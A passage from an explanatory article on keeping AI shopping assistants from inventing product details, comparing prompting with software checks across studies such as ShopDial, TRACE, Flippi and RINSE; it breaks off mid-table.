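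Even the strong prompt leaves open whether the model may infer unlisted facts from listed ones, such as that a nylon jacket will dry quickly. Nothing forces the model to obey the prompt, either. It could write "lining material: polyester" in its notes and continue from there, much as the models that Kalai and colleagues tested kept guessing after reading the penalty for a wrong answer.

### ShopDial and the set apology

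*Bottom-Up Synthesis of Knowledge-Grounded Task-Oriented Dialogues with Iteratively Self-Refined Prompts* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed shopping example of this approach. It describes how a team from Columbia University, Walmart and Arklex.ai generated ShopDial, a collection of 6,000 training conversations between shoppers and an assistant. Invented details matter more in training data than in a single chat, because a model trained on the conversations could learn to invent details itself.

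The usual method is to give a model one long prompt and ask for a whole conversation. Qian and colleagues argue that models overlook parts of such prompts, so they divided the work into three stages.

1. **Questions.** The team collected 20 questions written by people for each product category. A model wrote new questions about particular attributes, compared them with the human ones and revised its own prompt to narrow the difference. The prompt stopped changing after about six rounds. A further check made sure that each question was about the intended attribute.
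2. **Answers.** For each question, software picked a product and looked up the value of the relevant attribute, and a second model wrote an answer from it. The prompt told this model to begin with the marker "Unknown" if the data didn't contain the answer, and with "Not sure" if it doubted its own answer. Where the value was missing, the reply came from a template such as "I'm sorry, but I don't have the specific information for ...".
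3. **Joining.** Another model linked three to five question-and-answer pairs into a conversation, adding a greeting, small talk and a farewell. This model had no access to the product data. Its prompt therefore banned any further questions about the product, since it would have had to make up the answers.

The second stage used a model running on local computers, so the retailer's data could stay on site. More powerful commercial models could handle the other stages, which didn't need the data.

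ShopDial has 1,000 conversations in each of six categories: vacuum cleaners, diapers, sofas, televisions, food and clothing. A conversation averages 8.03 turns, of which 1.3 are "unknown" turns, where the assistant can't answer. Qian and colleagues included these so that assistants trained on the data would learn when to abstain. Some simulated customers get annoyed when the assistant can't answer, which gives it practice at staying polite.

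With an ordinary prompt, the model still generates the reply when the lining information is missing, so it can invent a lining instead of saying that the detail is unavailable. The set apology prevents this if software finds the empty field and inserts a fixed sentence in place of the model's answer. It is unclear whether ShopDial always worked this way. In one published conversation, the assistant replies that the product information "does not specify" whether some diapers contain recycled material. This isn't the wording of the apology, so the model may have written some of the abstentions itself.

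Before the joining stage, the answers scored between 0.98 and 1.00 across the six rounds on a large online retailer's automatic measure of whether an answer follows strictly from the supplied evidence. Those scores are close to the standard a shop needs. The answers scored between 0.94 and 0.96 on a looser measure of truthfulness, which also accepts common knowledge.

Qian and colleagues then compared finished conversations with ones from PLACES, a method that generates the whole dialogue at once. To make the comparison fair, they put the product database in the PLACES prompt and used ShopDial conversations as its examples. People rated 80 conversations from each set on a scale of 1 to 5.

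| Average human rating | PLACES | ShopDial |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 4.25 | 4.48 |
| Informativeness | 4.25 | 3.78 |
| Completeness | 4.18 | 4.00 |
| Coherence | 4.15 | 4.05 |
| Naturalness | 3.30 | 3.33 |
| Overall | 3.59 | 3.63 |

ShopDial gained 0.23 points on truthfulness and lost 0.47 on informativeness, possibly because raters found the "don't know" replies unhelpful. GPT-4o also rated the conversations and likewise gave ShopDial a higher score for truthfulness (4.70 against 4.55), but it gave ShopDial a higher score for informativeness too (3.95 against 3.55).

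The truthfulness scores are weaker evidence than they look. GPT-4o's instructions contained the conversation but no product record, so it could judge only whether the answers sounded right. The human raters used the same criteria, and Qian and colleagues don't report giving them the records either. Steyvers and colleagues found that people are poor at spotting a wrong answer from its wording. Qian and colleagues also give no margin of error for the difference in scores, which is fairly small. ShopDial differs from PLACES in several ways, so the ratings can't show how much of any improvement came from the apology and how much from handling one question at a time.

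In one PLACES conversation, a customer asks whether a brand of diapers has small parts that could endanger a baby. The assistant replies that the product has no small-parts warning code, "indicating you're clear of any small parts concerns". That answer was reasonable if the record contained an explicit value meaning "no warning needed". But if the field was blank, the assistant treated the missing value as evidence of safety. ShopDial's procedure for missing values would have produced an apology instead.

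### A separate list for unanswered questions

The escalation list in *Simplicity is Enough* serves much the same purpose as the null field, since it gives the product-questions agent somewhere to put a question it can't answer. The agent returns this list along with its answers, a combined reply to the customer, and a confidence score.

The paper is mainly about improving prompts automatically, and it tested the agent with three prompts. The first was the original. The second came from ReAPO, the paper's own method, in which a model analyzes the agent's worst failures, revises the prompt, and normally restores the earlier version if the score drops. The third came from GEPA, an established method that keeps a pool of prompts and develops the most promising. The agent ran on GPT-5 in every test, and GPT-5 also rewrote the prompts for both methods.

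| Prompt | Average score over five runs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.7% | 80.0–86.7% |
| Rewritten by GEPA | 73.3% | 65.9–78.5% |
| Rewritten by ReAPO | 92.6% | 90.4–94.8% |

To score well, the agent had to escalate exactly the right questions and give answers that either included the key facts or were judged accurate by an LLM. An invented lining would lower its score, but so would leaving out a listed fact or escalating a question that the database could answer. The results don't show how many of the remaining errors were inventions.

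Even so, this is the best evidence here that wording matters, because the score varied by 19.3 percentage points across prompts while the model and product database stayed the same. GEPA used a capable model to try to improve the instructions, and the agent got worse. A shop can't assume that a longer or more careful-looking prompt is better.

A prompt that works well on one model may also do badly on another. *Simplicity is Enough* includes a privacy test in which a model sends requests for help to an outside system and must leave out the user's personal details. On GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA's prompt protected privacy better than ReAPO's, scoring 93.9% against 88.9%. On Qwen3.5-9B the order reversed, with GEPA's prompt scoring 86.9% and ReAPO's 96.1%. Shazal and Koen have seen the same problem in shops. A smaller model often needs instructions that a larger one would infer, and a larger model may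 follow to the letter an instruction that the smaller one had been ignoring. They suggest starting with 50 to 100 test cases for each kind of customer request. For the rain jacket, roughly half the cases would cover blank attributes and half completed ones, and the shop would rerun them all whenever it changed its prompt or model.

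## The view that software should decide what the assistant may say

Even with the strong prompt for the rain jacket, the model can still write "polyester" where the record has a blank. People who favour software controls expect this to hold however good the prompt becomes, and even rare errors add up in a busy shop. Rajasekar, Tangarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Flippi*, report that 1.3 million people a month put at least one question to the assistant of Flipkart, a large Indian online shop. If one reply in a thousand contained an invention, there would be at least 1,300 a month.

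Program code is more predictable than a language model. A test for whether a field is empty gives the same result whatever the shopper writes. On this view, code should decide everything it can, and the model should do only the jobs that need language.

*MACS* (2026) describes an assistant in which a language model talks to the shopper and works out what they want, while separate software searches the product database and enforces firm requirements such as a maximum price. The paper concludes that the model "cannot hallucinate catalog contents". That is true of the list of products, because each product and its price come from the database. But the model still writes the sentences about those products, and it could invent a detail such as a lining.

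Researchers at the Chinese retailer JD.com, who created the *RealWorldShop* test, also built an agent whose software tracks the shopper's requirements, chooses the next step, retrieves products and checks each draft reply. To test how much this software helps, they ran the same model, Qwen3.5-27B, in several set-ups.

| Set-up | Successful sessions |
|---|---|
| Prompt only | 55% |
| Extra training | 65% |
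| Control software, no extra training | 71% |
| Extra training and control software | 82% |
| The same, without the final checks | 68% |

The software raised the success rate more than the training did, and using both raised it most. Success means that a simulated shopper reached a purchase decision backed by catalogue data, so these figures don't count invented details. The final checks also include limits on repeated searches and a block on outdated recommendations, and the researchers removed all of them together. The drop from 82% to 68% therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the check on product claims.

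### Filling the gaps in the catalogue

Software can help by finding the missing details about the rain jacket's lining and pocket size and adding them to the record before a shopper asks about the jacket.

The delivery company DoorDash does this with *TRACE*. A search agent looks for each missing attribute in the seller's text, then in data from commercial suppliers, then in product photos and finally on the web. It may use a web page only if the page describes the same brand, variant, size and pack count. It must store a word-for-word quotation and a source with every value. If the evidence is missing or conflicting, it records that instead of a value.

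A second agent checks each value against its evidence and gives one of four verdicts:

- **Pass:** the evidence supports the value, and the software publishes it.
- **Fail:** the evidence contradicts the value or doesn't support it, and the software blocks it.
- **Unverified:** the value is plausible and nothing contradicts it, but nothing confirms it for this exact product. The software publishes it.
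- **Uncertain:** the sources conflict, and a person decides.

The software also blocks any value in which the search agent reported low confidence.

DoorDash had people review the search agent's results for 500 grocery and alcohol products. The agent proposed values for 74.7% of the 2,497 attributes it looked for, and 98.2% of those values were correct. It therefore proposed about 1,865 values, of which about 34 were wrong, and left about 630 attributes without a value.

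The evidence for electronics and home improvement products is weaker, because the checking agent did the grading. It marked 97.4% of values as either a pass or "unverified". The search and checking agents both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they may miss the same errors. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the search agent, the figure was 78.9%. *TRACE* attributes the lower scores of other models mainly to unsupported or partial values, but a Gemini judge might also favour values that a Gemini model proposed.

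DoorDash publishes unverified values because an earlier version, which could only pass or fail a value, was too strict. In 87.8% of its disagreements with human reviewers, that version had rejected a correct value. But the checking agent is also instructed to mark a value "unverified" when a web search finds only a similar variant of the product, so a wrong value could be published.

Suppose the search agent finds a page about last year's version of the rain jacket, which had a taffeta lining, and mistakes that version for the current one. The checking agent finds only similar jackets and marks the value "unverified", and the software writes "taffeta" into the record. The assistant will then tell every shopper that the lining is taffeta. The strong prompt can't prevent this, because the model is copying the record correctly, and a later check will find that the reply matches the record. The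 stored quotation at least lets an employee trace the mistake to the wrong page. A shop that worries about such errors could publish only values that pass the check, since *TRACE* keeps its publishing rule separate from the verdicts.

Shops can also check the values they already store for errors. *Auto prompting without training labels* (Satyadharma, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2025) describes an Amazon system in which a model compares each stored value with the product's title and description. One example is a jacket described as keeping the wearer dry in heavy downpours, although its stored value for water resistance is "water-resistant". Water-resistant fabric keeps out only light rain, so the value conflicts with the description even though the two sound compatible.

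Spotting such conflicts takes knowledge of the particular attribute, so they had a model write separate instructions for each combination of product category and attribute. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 92.04% of the values the system flagged were wrong, and it found 90.23% of all the wrong values. With a general prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, those figures were 83.95% and 74.64%. With Mixtral 8x22B, the method found 69.46% of the wrong values in English but only 22% to 31% in Spanish, German, Italian and French. It also needs something to compare a value with, so it would miss the taffeta error unless the jacket's description mentioned the lining.

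### Retrieving the right record and variant

A complete record helps only if the software retrieves it. To do this, Flipkart's assistant, Flippi, first rewrites the shopper's message as a question that makes sense by itself, so that "what about the second one?" becomes a question about a named jacket. A classifier then identifies the type of request. Next, a model identifies the full product name, using a list of up to eight products from the previous turn, and the software fetches that product's specifications. Finally, the model that writes the answer receives the 20 specifications most relevant to the question.

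Flippi also uses the shop's inventory when it asks about a preferred colour or brand. Another service supplies the features and values that are common in the catalogue, so that Flippi doesn't suggest a colour the shop doesn't sell. This service doesn't cover every category, and the model can still choose badly from a correct list, for example by suggesting a premium brand to someone with a small budget.

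Errors become more common as a conversation goes on. Rajasekar and colleagues found that Flippi rewrote 98.65% of first messages correctly but only 83.96% of fifth messages. *Contextually Aware E-Commerce Product Question Answering using RAG* (Tangarajan, Rajasekar and colleagues, 2025), a related paper from the same company, reports that a model identified the right product name 90.03% of the time, missed a name that was there in 6.39% of cases and made one up in 0.75%. The software then looks for the closest match in the catalogue, so a made-up name could lead to the record of a real but different product.

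The classifier in that system recognised 95.59% of questions about specifications, but only 54.55% of those about variants and 47.27% of those about size and fit. To reduce the effect of these errors, the system fetches data for several kinds of question when the classifier is unsure.

If the rain jacket comes in two cuts with different pockets, retrieving the record for the wrong cut could produce an answer that matches the record but is wrong for the shopper. Checking the answer against the same record would not reveal the mistake. Human reviewers found that all the facts were correct in 88.47% of Flippi's product summaries, so about one in nine contained an error, even though the model had been given the product's details.

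### Withholding a question the data cannot answer

Suppose the software has found the right jacket, but the jacket's record doesn't list a lining or pocket size. If Flippi's model can't answer from the specifications, it returns a "not_answerable" flag. The software then shows a fixed reply and looks for the three customer reviews and three stored question-and-answer pairs most likely to help. One of those reviews might mention a mesh lining, and the shopper could see that this detail came from another customer.

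But the model raises the flag itself, so this safeguard fails if it guesses "polyester" instead. In a stricter design, software would check the field first and not ask the model to answer if it was empty, similar to ShopDial's fixed apology. Software can also score how relevant the retrieved text is before the model starts writing.

The difficulty is matching a question to the right fields. "Which fabrics does it use?" covers both the shell and the lining. "Will my phone fit?" depends on the pocket size but doesn't mention it. If the software fails to connect a question to a relevant field, it will pass the question to the model even when that field is empty.

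The system Tangarajan and colleagues describe also finds gaps in the catalogue so that the shop can fill them. The shopper's question about the pocket could therefore lead to a request to the seller, and the next person to ask might get an answer.

### Checking the reply before the shopper sees it

JD.com was already correcting machine-written product copy in 2021, using a method described in *Automatic Controllable Product Copywriting for E-Commerce* (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2022). The software used regular expressions, which are patterns for finding text of a particular form, to extract the values of common attributes from each draft. It compared each value with the one in JD.com's database and replaced it if they differed. For the rain jacket, a pattern built around "the shell is" would find "cotton canvas", and the software would change it to "nylon". People then screened the copy before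 customers saw it. The system produced 56,000 pieces of copy, but the published results compare methods of writing them and don't show how many errors the correction step fixed.

Pattern matching is fast and predictable, but it finds only the phrasings somebody thought of, so it might miss "canvas on the outside". Replacing a value can also leave a faulty explanation behind, as when "cotton canvas, so it's heavy" becomes "nylon, so it's heavy". And if the lining field is blank, the software has nothing to replace "polyester" with.

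Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination Detection in LLM-enriched Product Listings*, dealt with blanks by checking whether the original listing supported each new value. Their detector, built at Amazon, first uses cheap methods, such as searching the listing for the same or similar words, to flag every value that might be invented. A language model, Claude 2, then reviews only the flagged values, because paying for a model to check every product in a large shop would cost too much.

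They measured recall, the share of invented values that the detector catches, and precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. They also calculated F1, which combines the two. They published each result as a multiple of an undisclosed target, so 1.00 means that the detector met the target. These are the results when the first phase looked for exact word matches:

| | Short values, such as colour | Free text |
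|---|---|---|
| Values tested | 2,765 | 12,126 |
| Recall after phase one | 1.09 | 1.11 |
| Precision after phase one | 1.05 | 0.23 |
| Share sent to Claude 2 | 7.4% | 12.5% |
| F1 after phase one | 1.07 | 0.36 |
| Best F1 after phase two | 1.09 | 0.37 |

The detector worked well on short values. On free text it caught enough inventions but raised too many false alarms. Its precision after phase one was at most 23%, because no precision target can exceed 100%, so at least three in four alarms were false. Claude 2 barely improved the combined score.

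Jiang and colleagues give two main reasons for the false alarms. Free text is ambiguous, so even the human experts had to rely on their own impressions of what counted as invented. The experts also used common sense where the detector didn't. They accepted "walking" as a recommended use for a sandal, for example, but the detector flagged it because the listing never mentioned walking. When examples were added to Claude 2's prompt, the model tended to flag whatever resembled them.

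Newer systems break a reply into separate claims and check each kind differently. Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde (2026), in *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification*, use three kinds:

- **Actions**, such as "I've added it to your cart". Software looks for the action in a log of what the agent did.
- **Numbers**, such as prices and stock levels. Software compares them with the catalogue and the cart.
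- **Attributes**, such as a lining material. A language model compares the claim with the product's record and labels it supported, embellished, contradicted or ungrounded.

The "ungrounded" label covers claims about blank fields, which JD.com's replacement step could not handle. *SynthAVE* (2026) uses language models to check generated attribute values, and it likewise separates values that contradict the listing from values that can't be verified from it.

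Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde tested eight models with 20 to 35 billion parameters in simulated shopping conversations. Error rates ranged from 1.1% to 4.5% for numbers and from 5.0% to 25.2% for attributes. The two models with the highest attribute error rates, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3 30B, had unremarkable error rates for numbers, so a checker limited to prices and quantities would have missed their main fault.

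The attribute rates depend on grades from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which nobody compared with human ratings. When GPT-5.4 regraded 300 conversations from two of the models, its scores for avoiding invention were 0.052 lower on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The system also grades conversations only after they finish, so a shop would have to run the check earlier to protect shoppers.

JD.com's newer agent has a component called FabricationGuard that checks replies before the agent sends them. It compares claims about price, attributes, availability and compatibility with the latest retrieved records, and removes unsupported claims or rewrites them to express uncertainty. Unlike the company's 2022 method, it doesn't need a correct value to replace them with.

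### The rain jacket in a claim checker

Suppose the model drafts this reply about the rain jacket:

> It costs $90 and comes in black. It has a nylon shell and a polyester mesh lining, so it dries quickly, and your phone will fit in the pocket.

| Claim | Record | What the checker should do |
|---|---|---|
| Costs $90 | $90 | Keep it |
| Comes in black | Navy | Change it to "navy" |
| Nylon shell | Nylon | Keep it |
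| Polyester mesh lining | Blank | Say that the listing doesn't give the lining |
| Phone will fit in the pocket | Blank | Connect the claim to pocket size, then say that the listing doesn't give it |
| Dries quickly | No such attribute | Depends on the shop's policy |

Comparing values is enough to check the first three claims. The lining needs a separate rule forbidding any statement about an attribute whose field is blank. This rule removes "polyester mesh", although that guess is true, and it also removes "the jacket is unlined".

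The claim about the phone is harder to catch because it contains no measurement. A checker that only extracts values would find nothing to compare and let it through.

"Dries quickly" is a common-sense inference from the listed material, nylon, but it also depends on the lining, which this record doesn't give. Nylon generally dries quickly, and many people would accept the claim as readily as they accept that people walk in sandals. But a jacket with a nylon shell and a thick cotton lining would dry slowly.

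A strict checker would delete this along with many harmless remarks, while a lenient one that allowed it might also let through a promise that the shopper will stay dry on a week's trek. The shop therefore has to write rules for which inferences it allows, probably for each product category.

A better judge model may not settle such cases. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), GPT-4o checked machine-written property listings against the facts about each home. Its ranking of the models that wrote the listings closely matched the human ranking on hard attributes but differed on soft ones, where the wording matched the facts only loosely.

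### Where software control falls short

A reply can pass every check and later become false. If the price rises from $90 to $100 during the conversation, the model may repeat the old price from an earlier turn. *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce* (2026) proposes treating each approved claim as a permission with conditions. The software would record which facts the claim rests on, whether they are still current, which product and customer they apply to, and how the assistant may use the claim.

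The same proposal also covers blocked claims that the model later rewords. Suppose the checker rejects "polyester mesh lining", but the rejected draft stays in the conversation and the model later writes that the jacket feels airy inside. The new sentence names no material, so a checker might pass it. To prevent this, the software would also mark anything derived from a rejected claim as suspect. That requires recording where each statement came from, which is difficult when a model has mixed many sources into one sentence.

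Software control also doesn't remove the need to trust a language model. Code can compare prices, but in most of these systems a model still has to find the claims in a reply and judge whether the evidence supports the less precise ones. That model can make mistakes, and Jiang and colleagues warn that their own validation step can hallucinate. Comparing verdicts from several models might help, but it would cost more. It would also delay live chats, because the software has to hold back each reply until the checks finish.

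A checker can only remove an invented pocket depth or replace it with a statement that the listing doesn't give one. The shopper still won't know whether the phone fits until somebody measures the pocket and adds the figure to the record.

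## Whether a model told to admit gaps can recognise them

The strong prompt for the rain jacket instructs the model to say when the listing doesn't give a detail. The model can do that only if it detects that the record has no lining material. A shop may need little more than a good prompt if capable models reliably detect such gaps when told to look; otherwise, software has to find the gaps for them.

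Researchers test this by giving a model a question and a text that sometimes lacks the necessary fact, then counting how often the model answers anyway. The texts are mostly encyclopaedia passages, news stories and short advisory notes, and none of the tests uses product records.

### Enough text to answer the question

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a text as sufficient for a question if it supports some plausible answer, a definition that later work has built on. The answer doesn't have to be true, so a record that wrongly lists a nylon shell is still sufficient for a question about the shell's material.

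A text can be on the right subject and still not contain enough information to answer a question. In one of the paper's examples, the question is which country Ali lives in, and the only information in the text is that Ali lives in Paris, which could be the one in France or the one in Texas. Similarly, a record that gives the shell fabric is about the jacket's materials but doesn't establish what the lining is made of.

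Joren and colleagues found that models abstained less when given a text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without a text and 52% with one. Gemini 1.5 Pro's share fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of that drop is welcome, because the text often contained the answer. But the models also answered many questions when the text didn't contain enough information, and Joren and colleagues suggest that having any text may make a model more confident.

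Like the smaller models that Nguyen and colleagues examined, Gemini 1.5 Pro seemed able to detect a gap and still answer. Asked only whether a text was sufficient, it was correct on 93% of 115 difficult, human-labelled cases. Asked to answer difficult questions of this kind, it gave wrong answers to 40.4% of those with insufficient text. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports something similar for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Their internal activity reflected whether a problem could be solved, but they often failed to say so when it couldn't.

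This is a reason to make the check a separate step, as the strong prompt does when it has the model write "lining material: null" before replying. However, *PhantomFill* (2026), a test with more than 4,500 trials, reports that models invent a value when a form requires one, so the instructions should say that "null" is an acceptable entry.

### Twelve models told to reply "unanswerable"

*Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) cites a finding by Joren and colleagues that one model's rate of wrong answers rose from 10.2% with no text to 66.1% with related but insufficient text. A shop's assistant nearly always has related text, because it is given the rest of the product record.

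Chen and colleagues tested whether an explicit instruction solves the problem. They told 12 open models, ranging from 135 million to 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. Each model received 300 questions with sufficient evidence and 300 without, drawn evenly from six datasets.

The passages in the insufficient cases often came close to answering the question. One example asks when the director of the film *Parasite* was born. In the sufficient version, one passage names Bong Joon-ho as the director and another gives his year of birth. In an insufficient version, a passage saying that the film won an award in 2019 replaces the one about his birth, so both passages are about the film and one contains a year. Other cases remove a passage without replacing it, or keep the passages and change the question, for example to where the director was born.

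These are the results for seven of the 12 models:

| Model | Answered despite insufficient evidence | Refused despite sufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 99.3% | 0.3% |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 82.7% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 53.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.3% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.7% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 48.7% | 11.7% |
| Phi-4 | 40.0% | 18.3% |

The 12 models answered 63.6% of the insufficient cases on average and refused 13.9% of the sufficient ones. Even Phi-4, which had the lowest rate of unsupported answers, answered two in five of the insufficient cases. Larger models did better, but not consistently. Qwen3-14B answered fewer insufficient cases than the larger Qwen3-32B, partly because it was more reluctant to answer at all, and it refused more than twice as many sufficient cases.

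The test limited each answer to 24 tokens, which left the models little room to check the evidence first. Telling them to list the relevant facts before answering might have produced better results. But a shop that runs a small open model can't assume that the model will detect a gap just because the prompt mentions gaps.

### Judging the evidence before the model answers

Chen and colleagues conclude that a separate program should look for gaps before the model writes anything. Their program, RINSE, is named after the title of their paper. It combines three signals:

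- **Coverage.** The program splits the question into short overlapping pieces and looks for a match for each one in the evidence. A question about the jacket's lining would probably score low here, because nothing in the record matches "lining".
- **A possible answer.** A small reading model looks for a phrase that could answer the question and compares its score with the score for "no answer". This signal could mislead in the jacket's case, since "nylon" looks like an answer to a question about lining material.
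- **The evidence as a whole.** A language model with 1.5 billion parameters reads the question together with up to five passages. It doesn't write an answer. The program examines the model's internal activity and measures how closely it resembles the activity that sufficient evidence produced in training examples.

The program corrects each signal for the amount of evidence, puts all three on the same scale and adds them up. A higher total means the evidence is more likely to be sufficient.

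Chen and colleagues tested RINSE on pairs of cases built from the same material, one with sufficient evidence and one without, and counted how often it gave the sufficient case a higher score. Ties counted as half, so guessing would score 0.5. RINSE averaged 0.837 across the six datasets, compared with 0.746 for the best earlier method and 0.784 for GPT-6 Luna, a commercial model that they asked directly whether the evidence was sufficient. RINSE took a median of 36.5 milliseconds per question on one graphics processor, too short for a shopper to notice.

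The comparison with GPT-6 Luna is less favourable to RINSE than it looks. GPT-6 Luna answered only yes or no, and it gave both cases the same answer in 26% to 57% of pairs, depending on the dataset. Let a be the share of sufficient cases that a yes-or-no judge labels correctly, and b the share of insufficient cases that it labels correctly, with each case counted once for every pair it belongs to. The judge's score is then

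½ + ½ × [a − (1 − b)] = (a + b)/2

GPT-6 Luna's score of 0.784 means that it labelled about 78% of cases correctly, averaged over the two kinds of case. RINSE's 0.837 means only that it usually put the two cases in the right order. A shop has only one version of a record, with no second to compare it with, so it has to choose a cut-off score. The two systems' scores were also closer on pairs of passage sets retrieved by real search software, at 0.813 for RINSE and 0.800 for GPT-6 Luna.

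Chen and colleagues used RINSE with a cut-off to decide whether to pass each question to the 12 models. The share of insufficient cases that the models answered, when they should have declined, fell modestly from 63.6% to 51.1%. The share of sufficient cases that they answered also fell noticeably, from 86.1% to 78.3%.

One of the datasets uses invented news stories, so no model could have learned the facts in training. Shopping is closely similar, because a jacket that a seller listed last week is just as new to the model. On the invented stories, RINSE, which uses only the question and the evidence, scored 0.773. Four methods that examine an answer after a small model has generated it scored between 0.503 and 0.520, hardly better than guessing. One of the four checks whether several answers agree, so agreement between a model's answers about the jacket may be weak evidence that the record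 supports them.

RINSE may be more useful for free text, such as a long description that might not mention the lining, than for named fields, where code can check for an empty value.

### An instruction that worked on GPT-4o

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, got far better results from an instruction alone. The test had 50 items, with ten of each of the following kinds:

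1. The text contained the answer.
2. The text was empty or lacked the answer.
3. Two sources contradicted each other.
4. The text was on the right topic but lacked the answer.
5. The question had no answer in the text, and the prompt demanded a confident reply.

The model should answer the first ten questions and abstain on the other 40. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4o wrongly answered 15 of the 50 items and GPT-4o-mini 19. Neither model wrongly answered any when instructed to abstain if the evidence was insufficient, but each declined one of the ten questions it could have answered. Hintsanen reports this as a 10% rate of needless abstention.

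The small number of items could explain part of the difference from the results of Chen and colleagues. With no errors in 40 items, the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate runs from 0% to about 9%. Only the ten items in the fourth group closely resemble a product record with a blank field, and for those the interval extends to about 31%. The rate of needless abstention is even less certain, because one case in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. But chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap between GPT-4o's result and Phi-4's 40%.

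The models also differed in ability, which can strongly affect whether they abstain. GPT-4o was a leading commercial model at the time, and none of the 12 open models was comparable. In a second test, Hintsanen gave models 100 questions with no supporting text and told them to abstain. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained every time, but the older GPT-3.5-turbo answered 38.

Hintsanen's items were probably easier too. An empty text is a more obvious gap than the single missing link among relevant passages in the *Parasite* example. Even without an instruction to abstain, GPT-4o-mini answered only three of the ten items whose text was related but lacked the answer.

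Chen and colleagues measured how much the difficulty of spotting unanswerable questions depends on which questions are chosen. In the SQuAD 2.0 test set, they counted how many of a question's words appeared in the passage. This count separated answerable questions from unrelated ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.993, but it scored only 0.573 when people had written the unanswerable questions specifically about the passage. A model that relied on shared words would therefore do well only when the unanswerable questions were unrelated to the passage.

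If the prompt marks a jacket's lining as null, the gap is obvious. The model can easily miss it if the software leaves the field out and the shopper asks which fabrics the jacket uses, because "nylon" then looks like a complete answer.

Hintsanen also tested a software check without the instruction. The software generated three answers, tried a rephrased question and measured how many of the answer's words came from the supplied text, then blocked answers with a poor average score. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini still gave unsupported answers to 70% of the items with contradictory sources, because they picked one source and repeated its claim consistently. For these two models, the instruction worked better than the software. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the software worked better in the test with no supplied text, blocking all 100 answers.

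### What newer models do

*SAGE-QA* (Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke, 2026) reports a much larger test of more capable models. It used 10,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0, of which 5,010 were labelled as having no answer in the accompanying passage. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered between 8.50% and 11.26% of those 5,010 questions, while three open models, tested without extra training, answered between 28.88% and 51.06%. Newer versions of both commercial models have since come out.

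The true rate of unsupported answers may be lower. Sekharan and colleagues used GPT-6 Luna to check the two commercial models' answers to supposedly unanswerable questions against the passages. It rated more than 90% of those answers as supported. If those ratings were correct, most of the questions the models answered were answerable, and the models gave unsupported answers to only about 1% of the 5,010 questions.

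But GPT-6 Luna may be too lenient. In the test by Chen and colleagues, its judgments of whether SQuAD 2.0 passages were sufficient to answer the questions matched the dataset's labels only about 80% of the time. The labels could be wrong, or GPT-6 Luna could be missing the same subtle gaps as the models it was grading. People would have to reread the disputed questions to find out. Until then, these results support only a range of roughly 1% to 11%.

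Additional training also helped the open models. It raised the share of Llama 3 8B's responses that exactly matched the reference answers from 56.88% to 90.94%, higher than either commercial model. Matches include correct abstentions, but also answers that use the same words as the reference, so some of the improvement may come from learning the dataset's phrasing.

In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) studied questions that the reference material answers only in part, which makes them more like the shopper's question about fabrics and pocket size. In one, a student asks whether an overseas degree qualifies, what English test score is required and whether an average of 70% is enough, and the material might cover only the first two. Mohammadi wrote 30 such cases and ran each five times on two models.

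| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Missing parts filled in, no instruction | 71% | 90% |
| Missing parts filled in, with instruction | 0% | 6% |
| Covered parts withheld, with instruction | 0% | 7% |

Mohammadi's instruction told the model to answer only from the reference material and to say so when the material didn't cover part of the question. It worked well even on Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen3-8B, a model of about the same size, answered 61.3% of the insufficient cases in the test by Chen and colleagues. A lack of capability is therefore unlikely to fully explain the poor results in that test. Mohammadi's task may have been easier because the texts were short and the instruction said what to do when one part was missing.

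The models still tended to overstate the material. They turned "most programmes require 6.5" into "the required score is 6.5". In a shop, the same error could turn "fits most phones" into a claim that the product will fit the shopper's phone. When Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers, it found additions of this kind in 2% of its own answers to covered parts and 8% of Llama's. The more capable Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them in 17% and 19%, respectively. Mohammadi's labels matched Sonnet's on only 22 of 30 parts, so these figures are much less certain than those for missing parts.

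One run of a test may not be enough to show that a prompt works. In an earlier trial at temperature 0, one of Mohammadi's cases got the same verdict in nine of ten runs on one day, then the opposite verdict in all three runs six days later. A shop should therefore repeat its tests on different days.

An instruction to admit gaps also seems to help less when the evidence is misleading. Setiawan (2026), cited by Mohammadi, found that telling small models to abstain worked well when evidence was missing but failed when the evidence pointed to a wrong answer. A page about last year's jacket with a taffeta lining is an example of such misleading evidence.

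These results make the case for prompting considerably stronger than the test of 12 open models suggests. A capable model with a specific instruction now recognises most, but not all, missing facts in a short text. But every model in CARTBench, which did use product records, still made unsupported claims.

### Gaps in the middle of a conversation

Most of these tests consist of a single question and its answer, whereas a shopper may ask about a jacket's lining after discussing sizes, colours and three other jackets.

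In *Wizard of Shopping*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) generated 3,600 shopping conversations and, like the ShopDial team, tried to control what the models said about products. Software chose which features the customer wanted, didn't want or had no preference about, and the researchers prompted the model to work these into the dialogue. They used separate models for the seller and the customer in one set-up, and a single model for both in the other.

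The models playing sellers sometimes asked about attributes that nobody had assigned, and those playing customers sometimes made up requirements. In each conversation, human judges counted the lines that departed from the assigned features and preferences.

| | One model writes both parts | Two models take turns |
|---|---|---|
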